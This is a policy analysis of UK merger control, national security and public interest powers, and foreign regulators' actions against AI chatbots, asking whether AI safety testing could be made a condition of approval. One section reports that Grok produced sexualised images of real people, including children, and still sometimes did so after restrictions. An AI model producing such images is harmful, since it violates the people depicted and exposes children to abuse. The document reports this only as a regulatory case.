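The CMA's process also used up time. The case went to phase 2 because of a concern about stock pictures that the CMA later withdrew. If the CMA had not raised that concern in October 2025, the offer to sell the editorial business might have settled the British case before Christmas. The CMA had until 7 August 2026 to turn its decision into final undertakings, a month after the merger agreement expired.

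But the companies had some control over the pace. In December 2025 officials suggested that the companies sound out buyers early, and in February they offered to speed up the procedure. According to the CMA, the companies did not pursue these options early on. By July several buyers had come forward. In the CMA's *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* (2026), Margot Daly, who chaired the inquiry group, wrote that the process had reached "an advanced stage" and called Getty's decision "ultimately a commercial choice". Daly was defending her group's decision, but the filing supports her point that Getty had a choice.

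The condition also seems too small to explain the decision alone. The companies had described the editorial business as peripheral to Shutterstock, and had expected the merger to save $150–200 million a year by its third year. Most of those savings would have come from combining the stock businesses, which the condition did not affect. Both companies had also been willing to offer the sale eight months earlier.

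What had changed in the meantime was the value of the deal. Market Inference (2026), a digest of company filings, gives the terms for each Shutterstock share as $9.50 in cash plus 9.17 Getty shares, together worth $28.85. This implies a price of about $2.11 for a Getty share. After Getty announced its decision on 30 June 2026, its shares traded at $0.87, as Singh reported in *Getty Images scraps $3.7 billion merger with Shutterstock over UK scrutiny*. At that price, the same package was worth:

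$9.50 + (9.17 × $0.87) ≈ $17.48

This was 39% less than the original value, but Shutterstock's shareholders still had reason to want the deal, because their shares had been trading at about $14 before the announcement. Getty, however, had to issue a fixed number of new shares and pay a fixed amount of cash, so a lower share price did not reduce the fraction of the company it was giving away. In return, it would get a business that Peters had described as in decline.

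Shutterstock's shares fell by about 29% on the evening of the announcement, while Getty's rose by about 1% in volatile trading. Shutterstock later reported in its quarterly results that it had written off $173.7 million of its own value because of the termination. When Getty gave formal notice on 7 July, a week after the announcement, its shares fell by 6.8%, according to CP24's *Getty scraps US$3.7B Shutterstock deal after U.K. antitrust requires key sale* (2026). The first reaction is better evidence of what investors thought of the merger, since by 7 July they already knew it was over.

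Getty and Shutterstock behaved as these incentives would suggest. Shutterstock's chief executive disputed the CMA's findings but said he would keep working to complete the merger. Getty told the CMA that a sale of the entire editorial business was not plausible, while Shutterstock looked for buyers.

Debt gave Getty another reason for caution. It had to repay a set of notes bearing 10.5% interest if the merger failed, and its board immediately planned to hire a financing adviser. Stout's *Getty Images Chapter 11* attributes the later bankruptcy mainly to debt and legal bills, with competition from AI also eroding margins. The merger might have saved Getty by cutting its costs. Luke Stillman, an analyst Singh quoted, doubted that scale would have done more than delay the pressure, though he thought each company's prospects looked worse alone.

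The CMA's condition most likely gave Getty a lawful exit from a deal that its board no longer valued enough to finish. A buyer that still wanted the company badly would have sold the editorial business. The case is therefore equally weak evidence that British conditions drive companies away and that Britain can make them comply.

### Microsoft and Activision

In January 2022 Microsoft agreed to buy Activision Blizzard, the American publisher of the Call of Duty games, for $68.7 billion. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) dropped its initial concern about games consoles in March 2023, but it still worried about cloud gaming, in which a distant computer runs the game and streams the picture to the player. Microsoft already had 60–70% of this young market worldwide, and the CMA thought the company might keep Activision's games away from competing services.

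Microsoft offered to license the games to its cloud rivals for ten years. The CMA did not want to supervise the contracts for that long in a fast-changing market, and on 26 April 2023 it blocked the entire purchase.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that the decision was "bad for Britain" and that the European Union was now a more attractive place to start a business. Activision called the UK "closed for business" and said it would reassess its plans for growth there. In May the European Commission cleared the deal after accepting licensing promises similar to those the CMA had refused. In July an American judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to halt the deal.

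Britain was now the last serious obstacle. Microsoft and the CMA asked the tribunal to pause Microsoft's appeal, and in August Microsoft proposed a new deal in which Ubisoft, a French games company, would buy the rights to stream Activision's games outside the European Economic Area instead of Microsoft. The sale would cover all existing games and any that Activision released over the next 15 years. On the same day, the CMA formally prohibited the original deal and opened an investigation into the new one. It cleared the new deal on 13 October 2023, with undertakings that allowed it to enforce the terms of the Ubisoft sale, and Microsoft completed its purchase of Activision within hours.

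Microsoft got almost everything it wanted, and some critics concluded that the CMA had retreated after the American court ruled. But the CMA obtained a change of ownership that neither EU nor US regulators had secured. A French company now holds the rights to stream Activision's games to players in the United States because of the CMA's finding about competition in Britain.

Under the agreement as extended in July, Microsoft could have owed Activision $4.5 billion if the deal had failed after mid-September. Giving up the streaming rights cost it far less. Despite the dispute, Microsoft announced seven weeks after the clearance that it would invest £2.5 billion in Britain over three years, mainly in data centres for AI.

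### Meta and Giphy

Meta, then called Facebook, could not abandon its purchase of Giphy, an American GIF library, because it had already completed the deal. It bought Giphy in May 2020 for a reported $400 million without notifying the CMA in advance. In June the CMA ordered Meta to keep Giphy separate during its investigation.

The order followed the CMA's usual form, covering the whole Facebook group and requiring regular compliance reports. Facebook objected that this was far too broad for a company of its size and asked for exemptions. The CMA wanted more information before deciding, but Facebook went to court instead and lost, first in the tribunal in 2020 and then in the Court of Appeal in 2021.

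In October 2021 the CMA fined Facebook £50.5 million. Of this, £50 million was for deliberately failing to provide required information about its compliance with the CMA's order, and the rest was for twice changing its chief compliance officer without consent. Facebook said it had made its best efforts to comply. The fine was the largest the CMA had imposed for breaching such an order, but it was less than 2% of the legal maximum, which was above $4 billion based on Facebook's 2020 turnover of about $86 billion.

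A month later the CMA ordered Meta to sell Giphy. Other social networks relied on Giphy's animations, and the CMA was concerned that Meta could cut them off or demand more of their users' data in return. It was also concerned about the loss of Giphy's advertising service, which might have grown to compete with Meta. Giphy had sold advertising only in the United States but was considering other countries, including Britain. Meta shut the advertising service down when it bought the company.

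Meta argued that forcing it to sell Giphy was grossly unreasonable and disproportionate, and that the decision would discourage entrepreneurs from founding companies they might not be able to sell. Its public complaints were mostly about the decision, and unlike Microsoft and Activision later, it did not campaign against Britain as a place to do business. In June 2022 the tribunal rejected most of Meta's appeal but found that the CMA had wrongly withheld some evidence from the company. The CMA reconsidered the case and reached the same result in October. Meta said it was disappointed but accepted the ruling as final.

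Meta sold Giphy to Shutterstock at a loss in 2023, for $53 million. Changing fashion partly explains the loss, since Giphy itself had told the CMA that young people now found GIFs "cringe".

### Stopping and compelling

Of these companies, only Meta was forced to do something it did not want to do. It had already bought Giphy, so it could no longer abandon the deal, and ignoring the order would have exposed its large British business to fines and court action. Companies have learned from such cases to wait for the CMA before completing a contentious purchase, so that they can still drop the deal.

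The CMA's decision could not make Getty buy Shutterstock, or make Shutterstock sell its editorial business if it stayed independent. When Getty gave notice, the condition lost its purpose and the CMA closed the case. Shutterstock still owns the editorial business, although officials spent months designing its sale.

The CMA still achieved its aim. It had already found that blocking the merger would work as well as the sale, because British newspapers would keep both suppliers. Competition law protects the market as it was before the deal, and a company that abandons the deal preserves or restores that market. A regulator that wanted to change how a company already behaves would fail if the company refused in the same way, because the company would go on as before.

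Microsoft's case lies in between, because it accepted lasting obligations about games that Activision had not yet made in order to get the rest of the company. A regulator can obtain new conduct through a merger if the buyer wants the purchase more than it dislikes the condition, but the regulator cannot know this in advance. The outcome also depends on contracts the buyer signed before the regulator became involved. Microsoft had promised to pay billions if its deal fell through, while Getty had kept the right to refuse.

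### A more cautious regulator

The Next Web's *Getty scraps its $3.7bn Shutterstock merger after a UK regulator won't budge* (2026) presented the case as proof of the CMA's power over global technology deals, but the CMA's recent policy suggests the opposite. In January 2025 ministers removed its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, and replaced him with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. That May the government issued a formal steer for the CMA to support growth and investment, and to concentrate on harms that particularly affect UK people and businesses.

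According to a client note from the law firm Cooley (2026), the CMA now aims to clear every deal it can, with a remedy if necessary. For worldwide mergers with little specifically British effect, it increasingly waits to see what other authorities do. It looked at 881 mergers in 2025 and investigated 39 of them in phase 1, down from 56 in 2023. The number fell partly because more companies now send the CMA a short briefing paper asking whether it intends to investigate, so the fall does not prove that the CMA let harmful deals through.

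The Getty–Shutterstock decision fits the CMA's new approach. The CMA left the worldwide market for stock content alone, in line with US regulators, and acted only on the market where the customers were British newspapers and broadcasters. A merger between two frontier developers would look more like the stock-content side of that case, since they sell much the same models everywhere. Under its current policy, the CMA might well leave such a merger to US and EU regulators, even if it had jurisdiction.

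The CMA has also become more open to behavioural remedies. Its revised guidance at the end of 2025 removed the presumption against accepting them in phase 1. According to Cooley, these remedies are now more likely to be accepted if they last for a limited time, if the industry is mature and stable, or if a specialist regulator can monitor them. Frontier AI is neither mature nor stable, and Britain has no specialist regulator for it.

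The government wants to go further with its planned Competition Reform Bill, which would give the CMA's board a role in phase 2 decisions. Independent panels like Daly's now make those decisions. Ministers argue that the present system makes consistency and accountability difficult. Slaughter and May expressed serious concerns to the government about abolishing the panels without better safeguards for the companies. Cooley worried that the change could make it easier for a government to interfere in individual mergers.

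## Whether safety conditions could be attached to merger approval

The CMA's condition on Getty and Shutterstock covered picture libraries worldwide, although the harm it addressed was to British newspapers. AI developers also buy companies, and British authorities can block those purchases or attach conditions to them. An official worried about frontier AI might therefore see a way to require safety testing as a condition of a developer's next purchase, without waiting for an AI bill.

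AI developers do buy companies, and the authorities do attach conditions to mergers. But only some deals need approval, because companies notify the CMA voluntarily and only the national security rules require some buyers to wait for permission. The bigger obstacle to safety conditions is that each law lets an authority impose conditions only for a stated purpose, and no British merger law has AI safety as its purpose.

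### What a competition remedy can be for

When the CMA finds that a merger would harm competition, the Enterprise Act lets it remedy, mitigate or prevent that harm and any resulting bad effects, such as higher prices. Making a developer show its models to the AI Security Institute (AISI) would not restore competition, and the developer could challenge the condition in the Competition Appeal Tribunal. In the Sabre case, the tribunal gave the CMA wide discretion over facts and market descriptions, but the CMA would get much less discretion over the permitted purpose of a remedy, which is a question of law.

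A better legal argument would be that safety is part of quality. If two developers that compete for banks and hospitals partly by showing that their models are reliable were to merge, they would feel less pressure to test carefully, and the CMA could treat that as an effect of lost competition. The natural remedy would be to keep the two businesses separate, though the CMA might conceivably accept a promise to continue testing as before. But that promise would preserve only the testing that customers had been willing to pay for. A bank cares whether a model leaks its data, but it has little reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

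Competition might also make AI less safe, since a developer with a close rival has a reason to release early. A merger might then give the combined company time to be careful. The CMA can consider benefits to customers when it chooses a remedy, and a safer product might count as one. But Akin's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), a law firm's review of British merger policy, notes that the CMA still requires strong evidence of such benefits.

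### When ministers can intervene

Ministers normally stay out of merger decisions, but under section 42 of the Enterprise Act a minister can issue a public interest intervention notice, which moves the final decision from the CMA to the minister. Wiggin's *Press Ownership*, a law firm's note on the Daily Mail group's planned purchase of the Telegraph, describes how such a case begins. The CMA reports on jurisdiction and competition, and in media cases the communications regulator, Ofcom, reports on the public interest. The minister can then clear the deal, accept undertakings or send it to phase 2. In the Telegraph case the culture department, DCMS, called the minister's role "quasi-judicial", meaning she must weigh the evidence fairly and cannot decide for political convenience.

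The notice must name a ground listed in section 58 of the Act. The grounds cover the range of views and owners in the media, the stability of the financial system, and the country's ability to deal with public health emergencies. National security was also on the list until Parliament moved it into a separate law in 2021.

The minister can intervene in a deal even when the companies are foreign-owned. Law360's *Gov't To Probe Sky's £1.6B ITV Buy Over Public Interest* reports that the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, said she would intervene to protect media plurality when Sky, which the American company Comcast owns, agreed to buy ITV's broadcasting and streaming business. Broadcast reported that she also told two American companies, Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery, that she was "minded to intervene" in their merger. She dropped the idea when the CMA cleared the deal.

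A minister can add a ground to section 58 without a new Act, through an order that both Houses of Parliament approve. She can also cite a ground in a notice before it is on the list, if she thinks it should be there and then asks Parliament to add it. Gordon Brown's government did this on 18 September 2008, during the banking crisis, when Lloyds TSB agreed to rescue the bank HBOS. Its notice cited financial stability, which was not yet a ground. Parliament approved the addition in October, and the business secretary cleared the merger on 31 October despite the competition regulator's concerns. Public health became a ground in 2020. *The Enterprise Act 2002 (Amendment of Section 58 Considerations) Order 2025* (2025) replaced "newspapers" with "news media" so that the grounds cover online news.

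A government with a majority could therefore add AI safety to the list within weeks. But this would give it less power than the official wants, because the minister may only remedy effects that the merger has produced or is likely to produce. If a developer's next model would be just as dangerous whether or not the developer bought a particular start-up, the minister could not use the purchase to demand tests of that model.

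### BT's rescue of TalkTalk

Ministers most recently used these powers in a hurry in a telecoms deal. On 5 October 2026, BT announced that it had bought the main businesses of TalkTalk, a loss-making broadband company, out of administration, a British insolvency procedure. These businesses had 1.5 million retail customers and another million through wholesale contracts. Nandy issued an intervention notice the same day and gave the CMA two weeks to report. *Nandy intervenes in BT's TalkTalk deal, citing risk to life* (Young, 2026) reports that her department worried that a sudden collapse would cut off emergency calls, hospital communications and medical alarms.

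BT wanted the intervention. Telecompaper's *BT in talks with UK govt about possible TalkTalk acquisition* reported that, before the deal, BT's chief executive was seeking assurances that a takeover would not lead to a full competition investigation. BT then welcomed the notice because it would make the review quicker. The CMA stopped BT from combining the two companies' operations while it investigated, but the government let the rescue go ahead, giving BT what Law360's *Virgin Media Owners Ask CMA To Revisit UK Fiber Biz Deal* called a "free pass". The owners of Virgin Media O2 promptly asked the CMA to reconsider its objection to their own $2.7 billion purchase of a fibre company.

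Nandy wanted the review to consider public health, critical national infrastructure and the supply of services to vulnerable customers. Of these, only public health resembles a ground already in section 58. The government has since moved to widen its powers over telecoms deals that threaten infrastructure or continuity of service, according to a summary in TelcoTitans' *All Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) articles*. Ministers would probably add an AI ground in the same way, after an incident showed them that the existing list was too short.

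The case supports safety conditions less than it first appears to. Nandy used the power to help a willing buyer overcome a competition problem, whereas an AI minister would use it to make a purchase harder for a buyer that could otherwise expect clearance. The deadline would also favour the developer. TalkTalk's customers could have lost their phone lines if nobody had acted, but a developer can usually do without a particular start-up.

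### National security conditions

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives ministers their strongest existing tool. It took effect in January 2022 and applies to purchases of companies, whatever their turnover, and in some cases of assets such as land, equipment or technology. In the sectors the government considers most sensitive, the buyer must notify the government and get permission before its stake passes 25%, 50% or 75%. A purchase completed without permission has no legal effect, and the buyer commits a crime.

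AI is one of these sectors, but the definition covers only companies that research, develop or produce AI for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A start-up that makes a chatbot for writing letters is outside it. In March 2026 the government confirmed that it would also exclude "off the shelf" AI, though Akin's *Q2 2026* (2026) noted that the old definition would apply until ministers had put the change to Parliament. Ministers can still call in a deal outside the listed sectors if they suspect a security risk. If nobody notified them of the deal, they can do this for up to five years after it closes.

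The Act applies whatever the buyer's nationality, and British buyers have to notify too. The target can also be foreign, as long as it does some business in the UK or supplies customers there, so in principle a minister could call in the sale of a controlling stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. In April 2026 ministers used the Act on the purchase of a telecoms company in the Isle of Man, which is not part of the UK. The UK government's *Acquisition of Manx Telecom Trading Limited by Dunlop Bidco Limited* (2026) announced a final order that binds both companies and their affiliates. A final order blocks a deal or sets its conditions. *JT and CVC Get UK Gov Approval to Acquire Manx Telecom* (Jackson, 2026) reported that the reason was Manx Telecom's role as a critical supplier to UK government departments working on national security.

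Ministers prefer conditions to vetoes. Akin counted twelve final orders in 2025, only one of which blocked a deal, a joint venture between the British company Versarien and a Chinese materials firm. When the American company Quantum Design bought a business from Oxford Instruments that makes cooling systems for quantum computers, the order required it to keep supplying British government projects and to maintain the capabilities they needed. When a Chinese recruitment company raised its stake in the British recruiter Investigo above 75%, the order set rules for handling personal data. The Quantum Design order matters more for AI, because it shows that ministers will impose conditions on a buyer from a friendly country.

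The courts have given ministers wide discretion under the Act. In 2022 the government ordered LetterOne, an investment company, to sell the British broadband firm Upp. LetterOne argued that it had been forced to sell for too little and that the state owed it the difference. The Court of Appeal ruled against it in November 2025, holding that the Act's public interest purposes mattered too and that an investor has no automatic right to fair market value. Akin thought it would take "a very courageous judge" to overrule the government in such a case.

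Parliament did not define national security in the Act, so an official could plausibly argue that the term includes AI that helps people hack banks or make biological weapons. AISI already tests for both. But as with a public interest ground, the risk must come from the purchase. A minister must conclude that the deal has created or would create a risk to national security, and must reasonably consider each condition necessary and proportionate to address it. The conditions on Quantum Design and Investigo protected supplies and data within the business being bought, and did not cover products the buyer already made elsewhere.

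### Who would check

A testing condition would be a behavioural remedy. Under its revised guidance, the CMA is more willing to accept these when an industry regulator can monitor them, but AI has no such regulator. According to Cooley, acceptance is also more likely if the market is open enough for customers and competitors to notice a breach, but a customer cannot tell from using a chatbot whether its developer skipped a test.

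A suitable regulator can help check that merging companies keep their promises, as in the telecoms industry. In December 2024 the CMA let Vodafone and Three merge their British mobile networks, which cut the number of network operators from four to three. Macfarlanes' *Three is the magic number* notes the CMA's early concern that customers could pay more. The companies promised to spend £11 billion on their network over eight years and to cap some prices for three years. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, already knew the networks and had legal powers over their owners, so it could help the CMA check that they kept these promises.

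The expertise and legal powers needed to regulate AI belong to different bodies. AISI knows how to test a frontier model but cannot compel anybody. Ofcom has legal powers over search engines and services where users share content, but it has little reason to employ people who can judge a test of a model's biological weapons risk. The CMA can fine a company that breaks an undertaking, but it doesn't employ such people either.

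An undertaking could oblige the developer to give AISI a model, its documentation and time with its engineers. AISI would not need any new power, because the duty would rest on the company, and AISI could tell the CMA if the developer failed to comply. A national security order could work the same way, with AISI reporting to the Cabinet Office, which handles these cases. There is also a precedent for oversight inside the company. When the government approved the Indian group Bharti's purchase of 24.5% of BT, BT agreed to set up a committee to oversee work that affects national security, as TelecomLead's *UK okay's Bharti Global's 24.5% stake in BT* reported.

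The arrangement would have a drawback for AISI. Developers currently give it access partly because it cannot punish them. If its reports could lead to fines, even companies not subject to merger conditions might become more guarded.

### Growth without a merger

Even a well-drafted condition would bind only developers that made a purchase British authorities could review. Training or releasing a new model is not a purchase, so a developer could build a far more dangerous system without needing approval from the CMA or national security officials.

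Developers also raise money in ways that rarely trigger a review. In a funding round, dozens of investors may each take a small stake with no board seat, so none gains material influence over the company. A share listing spreads ownership further. The CMA found that it had no jurisdiction over Amazon's or Google's investments in Anthropic, though they were among the largest in the industry.

Licence-and-hire deals like Microsoft's with Inflection are harder to classify. Google made similar deals with the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 and the coding start-up Windsurf in 2025. The CMA treated the Microsoft deal as a merger, so using this structure does not guarantee that a deal avoids merger review. But the CMA has to find out about each deal, decide that enough of the business has moved, and consider the case worth its time. The national security rules can cover the licence, because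 technology counts as an asset if the buyer gains the use or control of it, but they do not cover job offers.

The rules on acquisitions also do not apply to a developer that simply builds a data centre or opens a laboratory in Britain. Ministers can still try to stop such projects. In March 2026 they moved to stop the Chinese company Ming Yang from building a wind turbine factory in Scotland, although it had offered commitments on data and cyber security. Akin noted that the legal grounds were unclear, and a well-advised developer would challenge a condition with an unclear legal basis.

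Attaching safety conditions to acquisitions would also hurt British founders, who are not the policy's target. Many hope to sell their start-ups to a larger company, often an American one. If buying a British company meant accepting safety duties that buying a French one did not, some developers would buy French companies instead, and others would offer British founders less.

### One start-up and one demand

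The hypothetical American developer this time wants to buy a Bristol start-up that has a product, an AI tool that finds security holes in software. The start-up employs thirty people, and its customers include other AI developers and a contractor to the Ministry of Defence. An official wants the buyer to give AISI every new frontier model 30 days before releasing it anywhere in the world.

The developer must notify the government under the National Security and Investment Act, because the start-up develops AI for cyber security. Officials have 30 working days to decide whether to call the deal in and another 30 to assess it, and they can extend the assessment by 45. After those 105 working days, or about five months, they need the developer's agreement to any further extension. The CMA can investigate at the same time under its hybrid test.

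| Condition | What could support it now | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep selling the tool to rival developers | Competition law, if losing it would weaken them | Lawful |
| Keep supplying the defence contractor, with the necessary staff in Britain | National security | Lawful, and close to past orders |
| Let AISI test models that use the start-up's technology before release | National security, if the technology would make them better at hacking | Arguable |
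| Let AISI test every new frontier model before release | Nothing | Unlawful |

The third condition is the most an official could reasonably hope for, and it is worth having. If the developer wanted to build the start-up's methods into its main model, the purchase would make that model a better hacking tool, and the government could say that the risk came from the deal. The developer would answer that it could have reached the same ability alone within a few months. Given how the courts have treated ministers under this Act, the government might well win that argument. But the developer could avoid the condition by keeping the start-up's technology out of its general models, or by dropping the purchase as Getty did, since a start-up of thirty people is unlikely to be worth a month's delay to every release.

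An order adding AI safety to section 58 would make the third condition easier to defend. The minister would no longer have to show a risk to national security, and could act on other serious harms to the public that the purchase made more likely. The order would need only the approval of both Houses, and the minister could issue the notice before they approved it, as ministers did for HBOS.

The fourth condition would need an Act of Parliament, because it has no connection with what the purchase changes. Parliament could in theory let ministers attach unrelated duties to any acquisition by a frontier developer. That would be odd, because the developer that bought the thirty engineers would have to give AISI a month with every model, while a rival that hired the same people one by one would not. If ministers had to bring a bill anyway, it would be simpler to require testing from every developer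 that supplies its models in Britain, whether or not it had bought a British company.

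## Conditions on selling an AI product in the country

A country can set conditions on selling an AI product without a merger to review, and those conditions last as long as people there can buy or use the product. South Korea has passed a statute that creates such duties for AI. Other countries have mostly acted under privacy, consumer and competition laws, many of which predate chatbots, and those cases show what a regulator can get from a foreign developer without new legislation. The companies usually stayed in the market and changed something, but how much they changed, and whether the changes were noticeable outside the country, varies a great deal.

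### A month without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order temporarily banning OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI took the service offline in Italy (Cyprus Mail, *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says*, 2023).

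In April, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) gave OpenAI until the end of the month to explain clearly how it used personal data, ask users in Italy their age, and stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data. By the same date, OpenAI had to let people object to the use of their data for training and have false statements about themselves corrected or erased, even if they had never used ChatGPT. Later deadlines covered an information campaign in the Italian media and a system to keep out children under 13.

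ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order, with changes that varied by region. Only Italians got a button to confirm that they were over 18, according to DataGuidance (2023). All Europeans got a form for keeping their conversations out of training, as Security Affairs' *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy's demands* reported. Users outside Europe also got some of the new information, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

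The age button is an example of local compliance, in which a company follows a country's rule only in that country and leaves the product unchanged elsewhere. OpenAI offered the opt-out form more widely, probably because the GDPR applies across the EU and any other member state could have made the same demand. Italy therefore got more from OpenAI than a country with a separate privacy law might have.

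OpenAI did not do everything the Garante had asked. It said correcting false statements was technically impossible and offered to erase them instead, which the order allowed. The Garante lifted the ban while the age-verification system and the information campaign were still outstanding.

### The fine that did not survive

The Garante continued its investigation and in November 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal ground and had never run the information campaign. It ordered a new six-month campaign.

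On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with its main base in the EU deals with the regulator of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national regulator could act. It set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the data breach, and in February 2024 the Irish regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's base. The court held that the Garante should have passed its unfinished case to the Irish regulator at that point. The Garante argued that it could still rule on breaches completed before the change, but the court found no legal basis for treating them differently.

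The fine had been the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe against generative AI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* describes the judgment as a model for other foreign companies, which could launch first and choose their regulator once an investigation begins. It also cites legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who doubt that Ireland can punish conduct from before the subsidiary was recognized, which might leave nobody able to do so. The Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court.

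A British regulator would not have this problem, because the UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU and a developer cannot move a British case to Dublin. But the fine took 19 months to impose and stood for 16, while the urgent order produced most of its results within a month. A regulator that can stop a service while it investigates can get the product changed without winning the final case.

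### DeepSeek's two answers

Italy issued the same kind of order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On 30 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's chatbot had become popular worldwide, the Garante restricted the company's processing of data on users in Italy. According to the Garante, DeepSeek had answered its questions by saying that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but DeepSeek cooperated far less with the Garante than OpenAI had.

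DeepSeek responded differently to another Italian regulator, the competition authority (AGCM), which also enforces consumer law. In June 2025 the AGCM opened a case about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as confidently as true ones. DeepSeek had shown users only a generic notice about AI, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. The AGCM closed the case on 16 December 2025 by accepting legally binding commitments from the company. AGCM (2026) announced similar settlements with the French developer Mistral and with Nova AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots.

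DeepSeek put a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window and promised to train its staff in compliance and invest in technology that reduces hallucinations. If it broke its commitments, the AGCM, Italy's antitrust authority, could reopen the case and impose a fine of up to about $11.6 million, according to The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.

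Only DeepSeek's promise to invest could improve the model, and so help a user in Brazil. It is also the hardest part to check, because the AGCM accepted that nobody can yet eliminate hallucinations and DeepSeek could cite almost any research as an investment. The warning is easy to check, but it only changes the text shown to users in Italy.

DeepSeek may have settled because the AGCM's demands were easy to meet. The AGCM wanted better labelling, whereas the Garante was questioning whether the company could lawfully handle Italians' data at all. The AGCM obtained the hallucination warnings under general consumer law. BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* (2025) points out that the EU's AI Act would not itself have required them.

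### Grok's sexualised images

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised versions of photographs of real people, including children. Elon Musk's xAI owned both X and Grok. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act, which include assessing the risk of illegal content and removing it quickly.

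X had already limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that it would stop Grok on X from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide. It also said it would block people from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, and Indonesia followed on 1 February, on condition that X kept its promises.

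These changes came within days, and one of them was worldwide. But no single country can take credit for them, because the European Commission, India and California were pressing the company at the same time, and advertisers and app stores had their own reasons to object. The changes were also only partly effective. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images of people even when told that those people did not consent.

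Ofcom could investigate X as a user-to-user service, but said it could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app. The law could therefore apply to the same model when someone used it on X but not when they used it in the Grok app. In February ministers promised to close this gap and put all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, formally warned users of tools that can imitate real people's voices and images, including Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff, an app for making fake nudes (Garante Privacy, 2026). Such a warning may deter some users, but it puts no duty on the developers.

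### Rival chatbots in WhatsApp

The clearest case of local compliance concerns access to customers. In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, announced terms that would stop companies from offering general-purpose chatbots through WhatsApp's business interface starting 15 January 2026, while Meta's own assistant would remain. Meta said the chatbots strained systems designed for businesses to answer their customers.

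In December 2025 the AGCM ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy while it investigated a possible abuse of a dominant position. It had extended an existing case to cover the terms about four weeks earlier. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, issued a similar order on 12 January 2026. Meta exempted Italian and Brazilian telephone numbers, so rival chatbots could keep answering people whose numbers began with +39 or +55 while Meta shut them out in other countries. By March the European Commission was threatening an order of its own, and Meta said that month that it would let rivals back in across Europe for a fee.

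These were commercial disputes, and neither authority was worried about what the chatbots might do. But they show how precisely a company can limit a concession when it can use telephone numbers to determine which country's rule applies. A company could limit any safety condition on the service, such as a warning or a blocked feature, in the same way.

### What the CMA has required of Google

Britain can already impose lasting conditions on large technology companies through conduct requirements. The Competition and Markets Authority imposed its first conduct requirement on 3 June 2026, nearly eight months after designating Google's general search business. It governs how Google's AI uses other people's web pages.

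Google places AI-written summaries above its search results, drawing on websites whose owners let Google read their pages so that people can find them. A newspaper that objected to the summaries had little choice but to let Google use its pages, because it needed to appear in the search results. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) obliges Google to let website owners keep their pages out of its generative AI without being penalised in the ordinary results. Google must also explain how it uses the pages and credit them clearly in its AI answers.

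The requirement extends well beyond the business that the CMA designated, because Google's new duties also apply when it uses content collected for search in the Gemini assistant or to train its models. The CMA used a rule about search to affect how a frontier developer builds AI. Lawyers drafting a safety condition would want to study this, since a duty attached to one product can extend to AI development if both use the same data.

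The CMA was more careful about geography. After Google complained that the draft might cover answers shown to people abroad, the CMA rewrote it to apply only to what users in the UK see. Publishers from any country benefit, so Google may have to leave a French newspaper out of a summary shown in the UK while still using it in France. Google already tracks where its users are, which made the limit practical. The CMA did add one term with effects abroad, to stop Google from demoting publishers in other countries for opting out in the UK.

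Training is harder to divide by country. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* notes that Google's existing control over whether pages are used to train Gemini works worldwide. It also reports that Google says it cannot remove pages from a model it has already trained.

Two more requirements followed on 17 June. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) makes Google rank pages by objective criteria, including in AI features. The other requires Google to offer a tool it already provided voluntarily, which lets people move their search data to other companies. This changes nothing for users today, but Google can no longer withdraw the tool in Britain at will.

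The process was slow. The CMA opened its investigation of Google in January 2025, designated it nine months later and published draft requirements in January 2026. Google had six months from June to comply with most of the publisher rules, so they took effect at the start of December 2026, nearly two years after the investigation began. Google has until March 2027 to let publishers opt out page by page. On whether publishers should get fair terms for their content, the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) proposed to wait a year and see. But in March 2026, two months after the CMA published its draft requirements, Google announced that it was developing opt-out controls, so the prospect of a rule had some effect before the rule existed.

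### Whether a conduct requirement could serve safety

If the CMA designated a frontier developer's chatbot, each condition it imposed would still need a lawful purpose. Section 19 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* allows three purposes. Under fair dealing, the company must treat users fairly and on reasonable terms. Under open choices, users must be able to choose freely between its services and other companies'. Under trust and transparency, users must have the information they need to understand a service and decide whether to use it. Each condition must also be of a type listed in section 20, and neither section lists safety.

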